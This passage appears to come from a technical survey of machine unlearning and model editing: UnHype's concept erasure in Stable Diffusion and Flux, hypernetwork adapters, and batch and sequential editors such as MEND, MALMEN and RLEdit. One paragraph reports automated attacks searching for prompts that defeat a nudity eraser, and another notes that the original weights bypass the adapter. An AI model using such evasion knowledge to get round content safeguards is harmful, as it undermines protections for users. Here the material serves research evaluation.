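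UnHype's hypernetwork generates an adapter for each user prompt. If it was trained to suppress cats, a prompt for a cat gets an adapter that suppresses them, and a prompt for a dog gets one close to zero. The list of forbidden concepts is fixed during training, so UnHype needs more training to handle a new one, whereas MEND can take a new correction without further training.

### Results on Stable Diffusion and Flux

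The team's first test removed one kind of object at a time from Stable Diffusion. CLIP then classified the generated pictures:

| Pictures that CLIP recognized as the intended class (%) | Erased class | Synonyms of it | Nine other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnHype, airplane erased | 6.1 | 8.6 | 98.7 |
| UnHype, ship erased | 5.3 | 2.5 | 91.3 |
| UnHype, bird erased | 8.5 | 11.9 | 98.6 |
| UnHype, average | 6.6 | 7.7 | 96.2 |
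| MACE, average | 9.1 | 12.0 | 96.7 |
| Unmodified model, average | 98.1 | 84.9 | 98.7 |

MACE, the strongest earlier method in this comparison, also uses LoRA adapters. UnHype erased more than MACE and preserved almost as much on average. But when it erased ships, average accuracy on the other nine classes fell from 98.6 percent in the unmodified model to 91.3 percent, the lowest of the eight methods. If a single class accounted for the whole drop, its accuracy would have fallen by about 66 points. The ship eraser also suppressed synonyms more thoroughly than the other two erasers, so it may have erased too broadly.

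The celebrity test used one hypernetwork to erase 100 people and preserve 100 others. An automatic face detector still recognized the erased people in 0.46 percent of pictures, compared with 3.5 percent for MACE and 5.1 percent for TRCE, another recent method. It recognized the other 100 in 86.4 percent of pictures, compared with 85.3 percent for TRCE and 81.8 percent for MACE.

For nudity, the team used 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures and counted the exposed body parts that a detector found:

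| Detections | Unmodified | Best other method | UnHype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 743 | 9 | 8 |
| Flux | 605 | 173 | 32 |

The lead is large on Flux but too small to mean much on Stable Diffusion. Image quality on ordinary captions hardly changed. The standard measure of distance from real photographs improved slightly on Stable Diffusion, from 14.10 to 13.45, and worsened slightly on Flux, from 21.32 to 22.15.

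The team also ran two automated attacks that search for prompts to defeat the nudity eraser on Stable Diffusion. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on none of 95 prompts and Ring-A-Bell on one, while both succeeded on about 90 percent with the unmodified model. Zero successes in 95 prompts is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3 percent.

Two further tests on Stable Diffusion involved erasing several objects at once. In the first, UnHype erased ten visually distinct classes, and a classifier recognized them in 3 percent of pictures, compared with 5 percent for the next-best method that preserved image quality. The second, harder test used five groups of similar things, with two members of each group to erase and three to keep. UnHype reduced recognition of the erased classes from 83.9 to 9.0 percent, while recognition of the kept classes fell only from 86.6 to 83.3 percent. UCE,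 an earlier method, erased more but reduced recognition of the kept classes to 5.6 percent.

That average includes some large losses. After the team erased golden retrievers and Labradors, recognition of Chesapeake Bay retrievers fell from 93 to 16 percent, while recognition of pugs and German shepherds reached 100 percent. Egyptian cats fell from 95 to 47 percent, and rugby balls from 93 to 51 percent. The nudity eraser also visibly changed some pictures of nude-colored lipstick and naked mole rats, and the team acknowledges that the suppression partly depends on keywords.

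The choice of replacement affects how far the damage spreads. When the team replaced erased cats with the general concept "cat", the suppression spread to every breed, so they used "animal" instead. When they replaced each of ten objects with an empty prompt, the pictures matched prompts about related things less well in all ten cases. The decline was largest for things related to the French horn.

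Training UnHype took 148 minutes on one graphics card, compared with about 41 minutes for ESD, an earlier method that fine-tunes the image model. The team reports that UnHype's training time is nearly the same for one concept as for 100. If ESD needed a separate run for each concept, UnHype would be faster from the fourth concept on, and 100 concepts would take ESD about 69 hours. But RECE, which computes its edit much more directly, takes only 23 seconds, so 100 separate runs would take 38 minutes. RECE did far worse than UnHype on celebrities, with 24 percent of the erased people and only 38 percent of the others still recognizable. UnHype can therefore save time over slow methods when erasing several concepts, but it is worth choosing over fast ones only if its results are better. Once trained, it adds about 6 percent to the time needed to generate each picture.

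### Synonyms and unfamiliar concepts

UnHype says that its hypernetwork can produce adapters for any concept described in text, without further training. The hypernetwork can output an adapter for any text, but the experiments don't show that these adapters work for concepts unrelated to those on its training list. All 100 erased celebrities were on that list. The object experiments tested synonyms, but some of these were on the list too. UnHype states that the training terms do not appear in the test set, yet it lists "a jet", "a plane" and "an aircraft" as both training terms and test synonyms for airplane.

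The nudity results are better evidence of generalization. On Stable Diffusion, the training list had only five entries, such as "nudity" and "erotic art", yet the eraser worked on thousands of varied prompts. This shows that it generalizes across prompts for one concept, but not that the hypernetwork can remove a different concept.

UnHype's design also makes this impossible to do reliably. If the training list contains ships and somebody asks for a picture of a submarine, whether the hypernetwork should suppress it depends on what the person who requested the removal meant by "ship", which the prompt doesn't specify. If the list contains only ships and somebody asks for a bicycle, the right adapter is zero, even if another person would like the model to forget bicycles. *MLUBench* (2026), a benchmark for removing knowledge from models that handle both images and text, says users should specify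 removal requests explicitly. It calls automatic extension to unrelated concepts highly risky because it could erase valuable knowledge.

A hypernetwork could handle new requests if it received the forbidden concept and the user's prompt as separate inputs. Researchers could then train it on many different requests and test it on concepts it was not trained to remove. *HyperErase* (2026) is a newer hypernetwork for erasing several concepts from text-to-image models.

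### The original weights remain

UnHype applies an adapter on top of the base weights during image generation and leaves the weights unchanged. Anyone who has the weights can run them without the hypernetwork and get everything it would have suppressed, without fine-tuning or a clever prompt. In the terms introduced at the start, this is suppression, however low the scores on erased concepts are.

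The same applies to adapters for language models. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) inserts small trainable matrices after selected layers and notes that taking them out restores the original computation. *MLUBench* describes a method that trains adapters for removal requests and sends all other prompts to the intact base model. This can help a company that hosts a model, because the company can undo a mistaken removal at once and outsiders can't switch the adapters off.

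UnHype makes a different adapter for each prompt. If a developer merged the adapter for airplanes into the model's weights and released only the result, the change would also affect prompts about dogs, which UnHype was designed partly to avoid. Merging would also achieve little for Stable Diffusion and Flux, because their original weights are already public. HyperForget has an advantage here because it generates a complete classifier that its developer can release on its own.

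### What carries over to language models

*Forgetting-MarI* (2025) describes O3, a language-model method that trains a separate LoRA adapter for each removal request and a gate that controls when to apply it. The number of adapters grows with the number of requests, so a hypernetwork that could generate them on demand would save training and storage.

Some hypernetworks turn text into adapters for language models, but their developers mostly use them to add knowledge or skills. *vSFT* (2026) lists task descriptions, documents, code repositories and agents' skills among the inputs to these hypernetworks. *SHINE* (2026), which turns a passage of text into an adapter in one pass, explains that they are hard to build because they have to translate meaning into weights, and because even a low-rank adapter for every layer of a language model contains a very large number of values.

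UnHype's switch would also be harder to build for text. An image prompt usually names what the picture should show, so its embedding is a good guide to whether the model needs an adapter. A text prompt may not name its subject, as when someone asks "Who wrote *The Shining*?" and the answer is Stephen King. The hypernetwork would have to recognize that prompts about his books, characters and biography need an adapter too. A conversation might start with horror novels in general and reach King several replies later, when an adapter made from the first prompt would be out of date. A developer could instead generate one adapter from the removal request and leave it on for every prompt. That adapter would have to affect questions about King and nothing else, as a MEND edit does.

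#### Strongly learned facts

The best evidence on whether generated adapters can change what a language model already knows comes from tests of replacing facts. Doc-to-LoRA is a hypernetwork that reads a document and outputs a rank-8 adapter, so that the model can answer questions about the document without having it in the prompt. *The Override Gap* (Cheng, Shi and Li, 2026) tested it with documents that contradict common knowledge, such as one stating that the British capital has moved to Birmingham. Gemma-2B with the generated adapters correctly answered 96.7 percent of questions about invented people and organizations, but gave the document's answer only 46.4 percent of the time when documents contradicted very well-known facts, such as the chemical formula of water.

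Cheng and colleagues explain this with two margins. Before choosing an answer, the model gives each candidate a score. Let $\Delta_{\text{prior}}$ be the base model's score for the old answer minus its score for the new one, and let $\Delta_{\text{adapter}}$ be the amount by which the adapter shifts that difference in favor of the new answer. The new answer comes out ahead when

$$\Delta_{\text{adapter}} > \Delta_{\text{prior}}.$$

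An adapter that shifts the difference by 5 reverses a lead of 3 but not a lead of 8. Doc-to-LoRA's training didn't include contradictions, so it didn't reward the hypernetwork for making stronger adapters for better-known facts.

Cheng and colleagues sorted 194 contradicted facts by the probability that Gemma originally gave to the true answer. The adapter's success rate fell from 68 percent in the quarter with the lowest probabilities to 16 percent in the quarter with the highest. The decline was less gradual on Mistral-7B, where the adapter succeeded between 55 and 59 percent of the time in three groups and 19 percent in the group with the highest probabilities. That last group contained only 16 questions.

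They also measured both margins for every question on Gemma, and the inequality predicted the result in all 194 cases. This is weaker support than it appears, because $\Delta_{\text{adapter}}$ by definition equals $\Delta_{\text{prior}}$ plus the new answer's lead over the old one with the adapter on, so the inequality holds exactly when the new answer scores higher than the old one. The test rules out a third answer beating both, but it can't show why some adapters are too weak. The comparison across well-known and little-known facts is better evidence.

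Cheng and colleagues strengthened the adapter by multiplying it by 1.75 in the quarter of layers where it was largest, which raised success on the best-known facts from 46.4 to 60.9 percent. Success reached 71.0 percent when they used a stronger boost for questions that the base model answered confidently, but this method still succeeded only 47 percent of the time on the quarter of facts with the highest original probabilities. When they put three contradictory documents into one adapter, it changed about half of the facts.

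The boost also has side effects. Multiplying the adapter by three in every layer reduced the score on questions about ordinary passages from 70.0 to 47.5, although boosting only selected layers kept it at 64.2. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, boosted adapters made from unrelated documents lowered Gemma's accuracy from 31.5 to 20.2 percent. Cheng and colleagues restored it to 31.2 percent with a filter that skips the adapter when the question and the document have no important words in common. If such a filter were used for removal, a question that avoided the document's important words would reach the unmodified model. The first version of the filter wrongly skipped the adapter for "What did WHO ban?" when the document spelled out "World Health Organization".

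These results suggest that famous subjects would be the hardest to remove with a generated adapter. A language model's training data probably mentions Stephen King many thousands of times, and a private person who requests deletion perhaps only once or twice. UnHype nevertheless suppressed very famous faces almost completely. Image models differ from language models in many ways, but UnHype's training is a plausible reason for this success. Its task loss compares the adapted model with the target for every concept on the list, so a concept that is not yet suppressed keeps producing a gradient that changes the adapter. A removal hypernetwork for language models could use the same kind of loss, since every removal request contradicts something the model has learned. For a new request, though, the hypernetwork would have to estimate from the description how strong the edit must be.

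Generated adapters can have problems with targeting as well as strength. Derehag (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA Analysis*, found that when Doc-to-LoRA gave a wrong answer about a single document, the answer often belonged to a different question about the same passage. Adding more documents caused substantial further interference. A removal adapter with the same weakness might suppress a different fact about a person from the one it was meant to remove.

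#### Would a larger hypernetwork help?

Dhankhar, Baha and Saparov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for HyperNetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models*, studied how performance changes with size. Their hypernetwork reads a few facts, one of them relevant to a question, and generates a rank-4 adapter for the later half of a frozen Qwen2.5 model. They trained it on 1.25 million questions made from Wikidata, then tested it on new facts, on three subject areas missing from the training data and on reworded questions from those areas. All the tests concern adding knowledge, not forgetting it.

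The loss followed a power law, $L = ax^b$, where $x$ is the size of whatever they varied. A more negative $b$ means faster improvement:

| Exponent $b$ | New facts, familiar subjects | Unfamiliar subjects | Unfamiliar subjects, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider hypernetwork | −0.096 | −0.100 | −0.036 |
| Deeper hypernetwork | −0.088 | −0.096 | −0.042 |
| Larger base model | −0.226 | −0.184 | −0.107 |

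Doubling the hypernetwork's width reduces the loss on new facts by about 6 percent, but it reduces the loss on reworded questions by only 2.5 percent. If the trend continued, the network would have to be more than 200 million times wider to halve the loss on reworded questions. Such slow improvement would be a serious weakness in a removal tool. A larger base model helps more, but a developer who wants to remove something from an existing model can't choose its size.

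The hypernetwork did compare well with fine-tuning. On reworded questions, its loss fell faster as the base model grew, with an exponent of −0.107 compared with −0.083 for LoRA training and −0.069 for training all the weights. The comparison may be unfair, because the hypernetwork may have received the test facts as input, while the fine-tuned models had never been given them. Dhankhar and colleagues write that no method had access to the facts during testing, but also that the hypernetwork generates its adapter from them at that stage.

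The hypernetwork's size is also a practical problem. The largest one for a base model of 1.5 billion weights had about 2.5 billion weights. Nearly all of these are in the output layers, which need a separate weight for every pairing of an adapter value with one of the 1,024 numbers that summarize the facts, so making the network 16 times deeper increased its size by only 1.9 percent. Dhankhar and colleagues suggest sharing the output layers across the base model, much as MEND shares one editor among matrices of the same shape. The hypernetwork is already smaller relative to larger base models. A narrower one for a 14-billion-weight model had 2.8 billion weights, a fifth as many as the base model.

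## Removing many things at once or one after another

A company that accepts deletion requests can collect them and make one large edit, or handle each one as it arrives. Editor networks have trouble with both. In a batch, the edits for different requests are added together in the same weight matrices and can conflict. In a sequence, each edit changes the base model, so the editor soon receives gradients from weights it was not trained on. Researchers have studied both problems by adding or replacing facts and scoring the new answers, so none of the results below shows that an old answer was removed from the weights.

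### Why summed edits conflict

MEND handles a batch by computing an edit for each token of each request and adding them all up. Let $S_j$ be the edit meant for the layer input $u_j$. Once the edits are summed, the layer's output for that input changes by

$$\Big(\sum_i S_i\Big)u_j = S_ju_j + \sum_{i \neq j} S_iu_j.$$

The first term on the right is the intended change. The rest is interference from other requests, which increases with batch size.

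Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output. One request is to raise the output by 1 for the input $(1, 0)$, and another is to lower it by 1 for the similar input $(0.8, 0.6)$. The weight edits $(1, 0)$ and $(-0.8, -0.6)$ each work exactly when applied alone. Their sum is $(0.2, -0.6)$, which changes the two outputs by 0.2 and −0.2, only a fifth of the requested changes.

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sharma and colleagues, 2022), which introduced MEMIT, compared it with MEND and ROME on 10,000 edits to GPT-J from CounterFact, a collection of false statements for models to learn. MEND took 98 seconds and ROME about 12 hours. But after MEND's edits, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in only 15.7 percent of cases, compared with 15.2 percent before any edit. On rewordings, the figure rose from 17.7 to 18.5 percent. MEND's specificity score,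 which measures whether facts about other subjects stay the same, was 83.0 percent, but only because MEND had changed almost nothing. ROME scored about 50 percent on all three measures, the same as guessing between two answers. MEMIT scored 98.9 percent on the edits, 88.6 on rewordings and 73.7 on specificity.

MEND did poorly on the test because its editor had been trained to make only one edit at a time. Tan, Zhang and Fu (2023), in *Massive Editing for Large Language Model via Meta Learning*, instead trained editors on large batches of edits and changed how those edits are combined.

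### MALMEN: one edit that fits every request

Their method, MALMEN, keeps MEND's editor but doesn't add up its outputs. It first works out what each edit would do to its own input, $d_j = S_ju_j$. It then looks for a single matrix $S$ that produces nearly the same changes for all the inputs together. With the inputs as the columns of $U$ and the wanted changes as the columns of $D$, MALMEN minimizes

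$$\|SU - D\|^2 + \lambda\|S\|^2.$$

This is a least-squares problem with a penalty on the size of the edit. Setting the derivative to zero gives $(SU - D)U^\top + \lambda S = 0$, so the solution is

$$S^* = DU^\top\left(UU^\top + \lambda I\right)^{-1}.$$

In the example, $DU^\top$ is the plain sum, $(0.2, -0.6)$. With $\lambda = 0$, the inverse turns it into $(1, -3)$, which changes the two outputs by exactly 1 and −1. But this edit is about three times as large as either separate edit, so it could disturb other inputs more. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the solution is about $(0.67, -2)$, which is a third smaller and makes two thirds of each wanted change. MALMEN learns a value of $\lambda$ for each layer during training.

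The calculation also requires the penalty. For a matrix with 3,072 inputs, $UU^\top$ has an inverse only if there are at least 3,072 independent keys, and a batch of 512 short answers provides far fewer. When Tan and colleagues removed the penalty, training stopped with an error on BERT-base, and the edited GPT-2 scored zero on every measure.

Training on large batches normally takes a lot of memory, because backpropagation has to store the editor's intermediate results for every token of every request. MALMEN avoids this by splitting the calculation into two stages. It first computes the edited weights without storing those results, runs test questions through the edited model in small groups, and accumulates the gradient $G$ of the loss with respect to the edited matrix. $G$ is the same size however many requests there are. Because $S^*$ depends linearly on each $d_j$, the chain rule gives

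$$\nabla_{d_j}L = G\left(UU^\top + \lambda I\right)^{-1}u_j.$$

In the second stage, MALMEN runs the editor again on small groups of requests and backpropagates from this gradient. The editor's parameters get the same update as in ordinary backpropagation.

Tan and colleagues compared least squares with plain summing on batches of 512 edits:

| Correct answers after 512 edits (%) | Edited questions | Rewordings | Unrelated questions |
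|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, summed | 79.1 | 75.1 | 72.9 |
| BERT-base, least squares | 93.0 | 85.8 | 89.5 |
| GPT-2, summed | 52.2 | 50.7 | 17.0 |
| GPT-2, least squares | 99.7 | 96.1 | 16.5 |

The last column depends partly on how many unrelated questions a model could answer before the edits, which probably explains GPT-2's low scores. On GPT-J, MALMEN made 8,192 edits at once with 99.7 percent success and 92.8 percent success on rewordings. MALMEN took 12.25 hours, including training, to make 16,384 edits, compared with 33.75 hours for MEMIT.

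The GPT experiments are weak evidence about removal, because the edits taught the models correct answers. Only the BERT experiment had to reverse something the model had learned, namely its classifications of factual claims as true or false. MALMEN's success also seems to depend on the setup. Li, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *EMSEdit*, made 16,384 edits with MALMEN and measured 46 percent success on GPT-J, 69 percent on Llama 3 8B and 79 percent on Gemma 2 9B.

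### RLEdit: training on a changing model

MALMEN's editor still learns from one fixed set of base weights. In *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025) write that earlier editor networks tend to fail after about 100 edits in a row. Their method, RLEdit, treats editing as reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to choose actions that earn a high total reward. The editor network is the agent, and each action is a weight edit that it chooses based on the current weights and the new request.

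Unlike MEND's training, RLEdit's leaves each trial edit in place and makes the next one on top of it. Let $L_t$ combine the same two losses as in MEND for request $t$, and let $\Delta_t$ be the weight edit. The reward at step $t$ is

$$r_t = -\left(L_t + \sum_{i=1}^{10} 0.95^i L_{t-i} + \eta\|\Delta_t\|^2\right).$$

The sum re-evaluates the ten previous requests on the current model and gives older ones slightly less weight. The last term penalizes large edits. After a whole sequence, the optimizer adds up the rewards and adjusts the editor once. The reward is an ordinary loss with the sign reversed, so RLEdit can backpropagate through it instead of estimating how an action affects the reward, as many reinforcement learning methods have to.

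Li, Jiang and colleagues tested RLEdit on Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. After RLEdit made 8,000 zsRE edits in batches of 20, Llama gave the new answer to 89.4 percent of the edited questions. The figure was 86.8 percent with AlphaEdit, 9.9 percent with MALMEN and zero with MEND. Retraining MALMEN's editor after every three batches raised its score only to 12.2 percent. With 20,000 edits in batches of 100, RLEdit scored 91.4 percent on zsRE and 94.0 percent on FEVER, a set of claims the model must judge true or false.

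These results support the claim that RLEdit keeps working past 20,000 edits, at least in large batches and on one model. The claim that earlier editors fail after about 100 edits is too general. On Gemma, MALMEN still scored 94.6 percent after 8,000 FEVER edits, compared with 95.4 percent for RLEdit. RLEdit also had no clear lead on CounterFact. After 10,000 edits to Llama, RLEdit and AlphaEdit both scored about 80 percent on the edits themselves, but on rewordings AlphaEdit scored 75 percent and RLEdit only 62 percent.

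The ablations of RLEdit suggest that most of its benefit comes from training on a changing model. When Li, Jiang and colleagues removed the sequence training, success on 2,000 zsRE edits to Llama fell from 88.7 to 0.6 percent. Without the term for past requests, success was 88.6 percent, although success on rewordings fell by almost three points. Removing the size penalty made almost no difference to either measure. The researchers credit the term for past requests with helping RLEdit last beyond 10,000 edits, but 2,000 edits are too few to test that.

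### One request at a time

*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) tested edits that each contained a single fact. On Llama 3 8B, RLEdit had 93.8 percent success for the first 300 zsRE edits. After 6,000 edits, it scored zero on the edited questions, on rewordings and on unrelated questions. All three scores were also zero with GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and on CounterFact as well as zsRE. MEND was already at zero after 300 edits.

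This seems to contradict the earlier results, but the number of facts may matter less than the number of separate changes to the weights. An edit of 100 facts is still only one change:

| RLEdit on Llama 3 8B and zsRE | Facts per change | Changes | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Jiang and colleagues | 100 | 200 | 91.4 |
| Li, Jiang and colleagues | 20 | 400 | 89.4 |
| Li, Ji and colleagues | 30 | 600 | 90.2 |
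| Li, Ji and colleagues | 4 | 600 | up to 85.8 |
| Liu, Liu and colleagues | 1 | 300 | 93.8 |
| Liu, Liu and colleagues | 1 | 6,000 | 0 |

RLEdit still worked after 600 changes but had failed by 6,000. The experiments also differ in other ways, so comparing them can't establish the cause. But Li, Jiang and colleagues had already found that when edits are very frequent and batches very small, the editor's training becomes unstable and often fails to converge.

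Liu, Liu and colleagues also describe a way around the problem for direct editing. MEMIT's formula for a batch depends on two sums over the requests, $A$ and $B$, so a developer can add each new request to the sums and recompute the whole edit from the original weights $W_0$:

$$W_t = W_0 + B_tA_t^{-1}.$$

When each layer has its own editing objective, handling requests one after another gives exactly the same result as handling all the requests so far in a single batch. This approach scored 97.7 percent in the test in which RLEdit fell to zero.

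The same approach could probably work for an editor network, although nobody seems to have tried it. MALMEN's solution also consists of two sums, $DU^\top$ and $UU^\top$. If the developer always ran the editor on the original model and added the results to these sums, the editor would never receive gradients from unfamiliar weights. But it would still need to be trained on batches as large as the eventual total.

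### UltraEdit: no trained editor

*UltraEdit* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses no editor network. Like MEND, it takes the layer's input and the backward signal and rescales every entry. It then multiplies the rescaled signal by a step size and by the squared length of the rescaled input to get the desired change for each request. A least-squares formula like MALMEN's, with $\lambda = 1$, combines these changes. The result is close to what MALMEN would produce with an untrained editor.

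UltraEdit updates the means and variances for this rescaling with every batch, whereas MEND computes them once from its training examples. Over 20,000 zsRE edits, averaged across three models, Gu, Huang and colleagues measured 84.5 percent success with the updates and 1.1 percent when they froze the statistics. Success was 36.2 percent without any rescaling, so using outdated statistics was worse than not rescaling at all. Some of MEND's trouble with sequences may have the same cause, and an easy way to test this would be to update its statistics with every batch too.

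UltraEdit needs less than a quarter of the memory of earlier leading methods and is more than seven times as fast. On Llama 3 8B, its success rate was still 83.5 percent after 2 million edits on a dataset that its developers built from Wikidata. At 100 facts per batch, that is 20,000 separate changes, far more than RLEdit has withstood. The November 2026 comparison did not include UltraEdit, so its performance when editing one fact at a time remains uncertain.

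### What EMSEdit and HiEdit add

EMSEdit again uses trained editors but edits the model twice for each request. After the first edit, it computes a new gradient on the changed model and uses it to make the second. For sequential edits, each step has its own editor network. EMSEdit also replaces the loss that penalizes changed predictions with a penalty on the size of the weight change, because the original loss took up 43 percent of training time for sequential edits and 29 percent for batch edits.

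Two studies compared these methods on zsRE. Gu, Huang and colleagues made 20,000 edits in batches of 100, and Li, Ji and colleagues made 18,000 in batches of 30:

| Edited / unrelated questions (%) | GPT-J | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| RLEdit, tested by Gu, Huang and colleagues | 73.3 / 22.0 | 91.3 / 41.9 |
| UltraEdit, same test | 78.0 / 27.1 | 90.1 / 49.5 |
| RLEdit, tested by Li, Ji and colleagues | 83.8 / 29.1 | 90.2 / 42.0 |
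| UltraEdit, same test | 65.5 / 31.3 | 87.4 / 49.9 |
| EMSEdit, same test | 93.6 / 30.6 | 95.4 / 42.2 |

On GPT-J, UltraEdit beats RLEdit by 5 points in the test by UltraEdit's developers but loses by 18 points in the other study. A lead of a few points in either study is therefore weak evidence that one method is better. EMSEdit has a larger advantage on CounterFact, where its success rate on Llama after 8,000 sequential edits was 94 percent, compared with 64 percent for both RLEdit and UltraEdit.

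Much of EMSEdit's gain comes from the second edit. Adding a second editing step to MALMEN, RLEdit and UltraEdit raised their average scores by 7 to 10 percent. With four editing steps per request, however, EMSEdit's success in a sequence of edits fell from 96 to 55 percent. The second edit also reduces the editor's need for training data. In one test, EMSEdit's editor surpassed MALMEN's best result after a single training step.

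The size penalty may be riskier, since De Cao and colleagues had found that limiting the size of a weight change protected a model's other answers far less well than limiting the change in its predictions. EMSEdit did about as well as RLEdit on unrelated questions in the zsRE sequence. But when Li, Ji and colleagues applied 8,192 CounterFact edits to Llama in one batch, EMSEdit preserved 58 percent of unrelated facts and MALMEN preserved 78 percent. Part of this difference comes from MALMEN changing less, as it made only 51 percent of the edits and EMSEdit made 98 percent.

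*HiEdit* edits fewer layers to limit damage. A network scores every candidate layer from the gradient vectors and selects the highest-scoring ones. In training, this network is rewarded according to how much better the partial edit does than an edit to all the layers. HiEdit improved on RLEdit by an average of 8.48 percent while changing only half the layers. One possible weakness is that it compares predictions on unrelated inputs with those of the model just before the edit, whereas RLEdit compares them with those of the original model. A small drift at each of several thousand steps would therefore reduce HiEdit's reward only slightly, even if the total drift was large.

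### A stream of deletion requests

One person's deletion request may cover many facts. At 20 facts per person, as in TOFU, 20,000 edits would cover only 1,000 people. A company could keep the number of separate changes low by collecting requests and applying them monthly, but at RLEdit's 91.4 percent success rate, about 1,700 of the 20,000 facts would remain. That might be acceptable when updating a model's general knowledge, but when the goal is deletion, each remaining fact could mean the company has not met someone's request.

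Deletions also differ from corrections in having similar targets. Corrections push the model toward many different answers, while refusals all push it toward the same one. Suppose that the layer's input for every novelist has one component that all novelists share and another, equally large, that is unique to the person. If $n$ novelists ask for deletion and each request needs the same change $d$, the smallest edit that satisfies them all changes the output for any other novelist by

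$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,d.$$

With one request, other novelists get half of the change that produces a refusal. With nine requests they get 90 percent of it, and with 99 they get 99 percent. If the requests needed different changes, $d$ would be their average, which could be close to zero. Real inputs are less tidy, but the example shows how a least-squares edit could satisfy every request and still make the model refuse to discuss other novelists. Adding 90 novelists whom the model should remember, each with a wanted change of zero, would cut the effect of nine requests on everyone else from 90 to 9 percent. MEMIT's formula includes inputs to preserve, but MALMEN's doesn't, so its editor would have to learn this protection from closely related questions during training.

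Deletions also have to survive later edits. RLEdit's reward covers only the previous ten steps, so an editor could get a high reward while slowly undoing older edits. To catch this, a test of deletion would need to recheck every earlier request, using the original question and rewordings of it, and again after brief fine-tuning.

Recomputing everything from the original weights would prevent this gradual decay, but it has a serious drawback for privacy. The company would have to keep the original model, which still contains everything it had promised to delete, for as long as it accepted new requests.

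## Side effects on other behavior and reach to paraphrases

Even a single edit can miss some rewordings of a request and change answers it should leave alone. An edit that makes a model forget who wrote *The Shining* should also work for "Whose novel is *The Shining*?" but not affect "Who wrote *Rosemary's Baby*?". Yet the *Rosemary's Baby* question is worded more like "Who wrote *The Shining*?" than the paraphrase is. An editor network has to learn from its training examples alone which similarities matter.

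### Why reach and locality conflict

A MEND edit changes a layer's output for an input $v$ in proportion to $\tilde{u} \cdot v$. Let $u$ be the input for the original question, $p$ the input for a rewording, and $n$ the input for a neighbor, meaning a similar question whose answer should stay the same. If we scale $\tilde{u}$ so that $\tilde{u} \cdot u = 1$, a perfect edit has $\tilde{u} \cdot p = 1$ and $\tilde{u} \cdot n = 0$, and therefore $\tilde{u} \cdot (p - n) = 1$. The dot product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths, so

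$$\|\tilde{u}\| \ge \frac{1}{\|p - n\|}.$$

Halving the distance between the rewording and the neighbor doubles the minimum length of $\tilde{u}$. A longer $\tilde{u}$ tends to have larger products with other inputs, so an edit that separates close neighbors may also disturb questions farther away.

Some combinations of questions are harder still. Suppose the layer's input is the sum of one vector for the book and another for what the question asks about it. Writing $g$ for the strength of the edit, $\tilde{u} \cdot v$, we get

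$$g(\text{Shining, author}) + g(\text{Rosemary, year}) = g(\text{Shining, year}) + g(\text{Rosemary, author}).$$

The edit should have strength 1 for the author of *The Shining*, and strength 0 for its year of publication and for the author of *Rosemary's Baby*. The equation then forces a strength of −1 for the year of *Rosemary's Baby*, so the edit affects that question as strongly as the original one, but in the opposite direction. Real models combine the parts of a question in more complicated ways, and MEND edits several layers, so this constraint need not hold exactly. But when questions overlap like this, an edit to a single layer must trade off changing the target answer against preserving the others.

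Few of the random questions in MEND's training are about who wrote a book, so an editor that applied every authorship edit to all books would rarely be penalized. The error about Opel was one of several that Mitchell and colleagues found. After they edited a small T5 model to give the name of Mexico's president, it gave the same name for the vice president. A larger model, edited to say that Michael Jackson recorded *Thriller*, also named him as the band behind *Back in Black*, although it still credited Pink Floyd with *Dark Side of the Moon*.

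The rewordings in the training data are narrow too. Questions were reworded by translating them into another language and back, and Wikipedia passages by cutting off the beginning. After an edit about who designed the Burj Khalifa, the larger T5 model gave the new answer when asked which firm was behind the design, but not when asked "What firm did the Burj Khalifa?". R2F extends its reach by averaging gradients over several rewordings, but these rewordings contain no information about neighbors.

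### The CounterFact comparison

Random questions are also a poor test of locality, so Meng and colleagues built CounterFact when they introduced ROME. Each of its 21,919 records has a false statement, two rewordings of it, and ten prompts about neighbors, which are other subjects that share the old answer. If the false statement places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, a neighbor might be the Louvre, which is also in Paris. In this example, the paraphrase score is the share of rewordings for which the edited model gives Rome a higher probability than Paris. The neighborhood score is the share of neighbor prompts for which Paris is still more probable than Rome.

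In 2022, Meng and colleagues compared editors on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, making one edit at a time. The edits replaced facts, so the scores are only indirect evidence about removal:

| GPT-2 XL (%) | Edited statement | Rewordings | Neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| KnowledgeEditor | 84.3 | 75.4 | 30.9 |
| KnowledgeEditor, trained on CounterFact | 99.9 | 95.8 | 6.9 |
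| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| MEND, trained on CounterFact | 100.0 | 97.0 | 5.5 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

The standard versions of MEND and KnowledgeEditor were trained on Wikipedia passages, not on short statements like CounterFact's. MEND made nearly every edit but failed on a third of the rewordings. Training it on 10,000 CounterFact examples almost eliminated those failures, but its neighborhood score fell from 37.9 to 5.5 percent. After an edit that placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model would now usually place the Louvre there too. Meng and colleagues combined the scores for edits, rewordings and neighborhood using a harmonic mean, which is low if any of the three is low. The retrained MEND scored 14.9 on this measure, below the unedited model's 30.5.

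Training on the right kind of request improved reach but made locality much worse, probably because Meng and colleagues kept MEND's default settings, under which the unrelated inputs are random. The new examples would then have taught the editor to extend an edit to similar statements without teaching it which ones to leave unchanged. The retrained editor also made stronger edits, raising the new answer's average lead over the old one on the edited statement from 71 to 99 percentage points. Scaling those edits down might have preserved the original answers for some neighboring statements but lost the new answer for some rewordings.

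Nearly all of this damage would have gone unnoticed on zsRE, where the unrelated questions are random. The unedited GPT-2 XL answered 24.2 percent of them correctly. After editing with each of seven editors, including a version of MEND trained on zsRE, it answered between 23.2 and 24.9 percent correctly.

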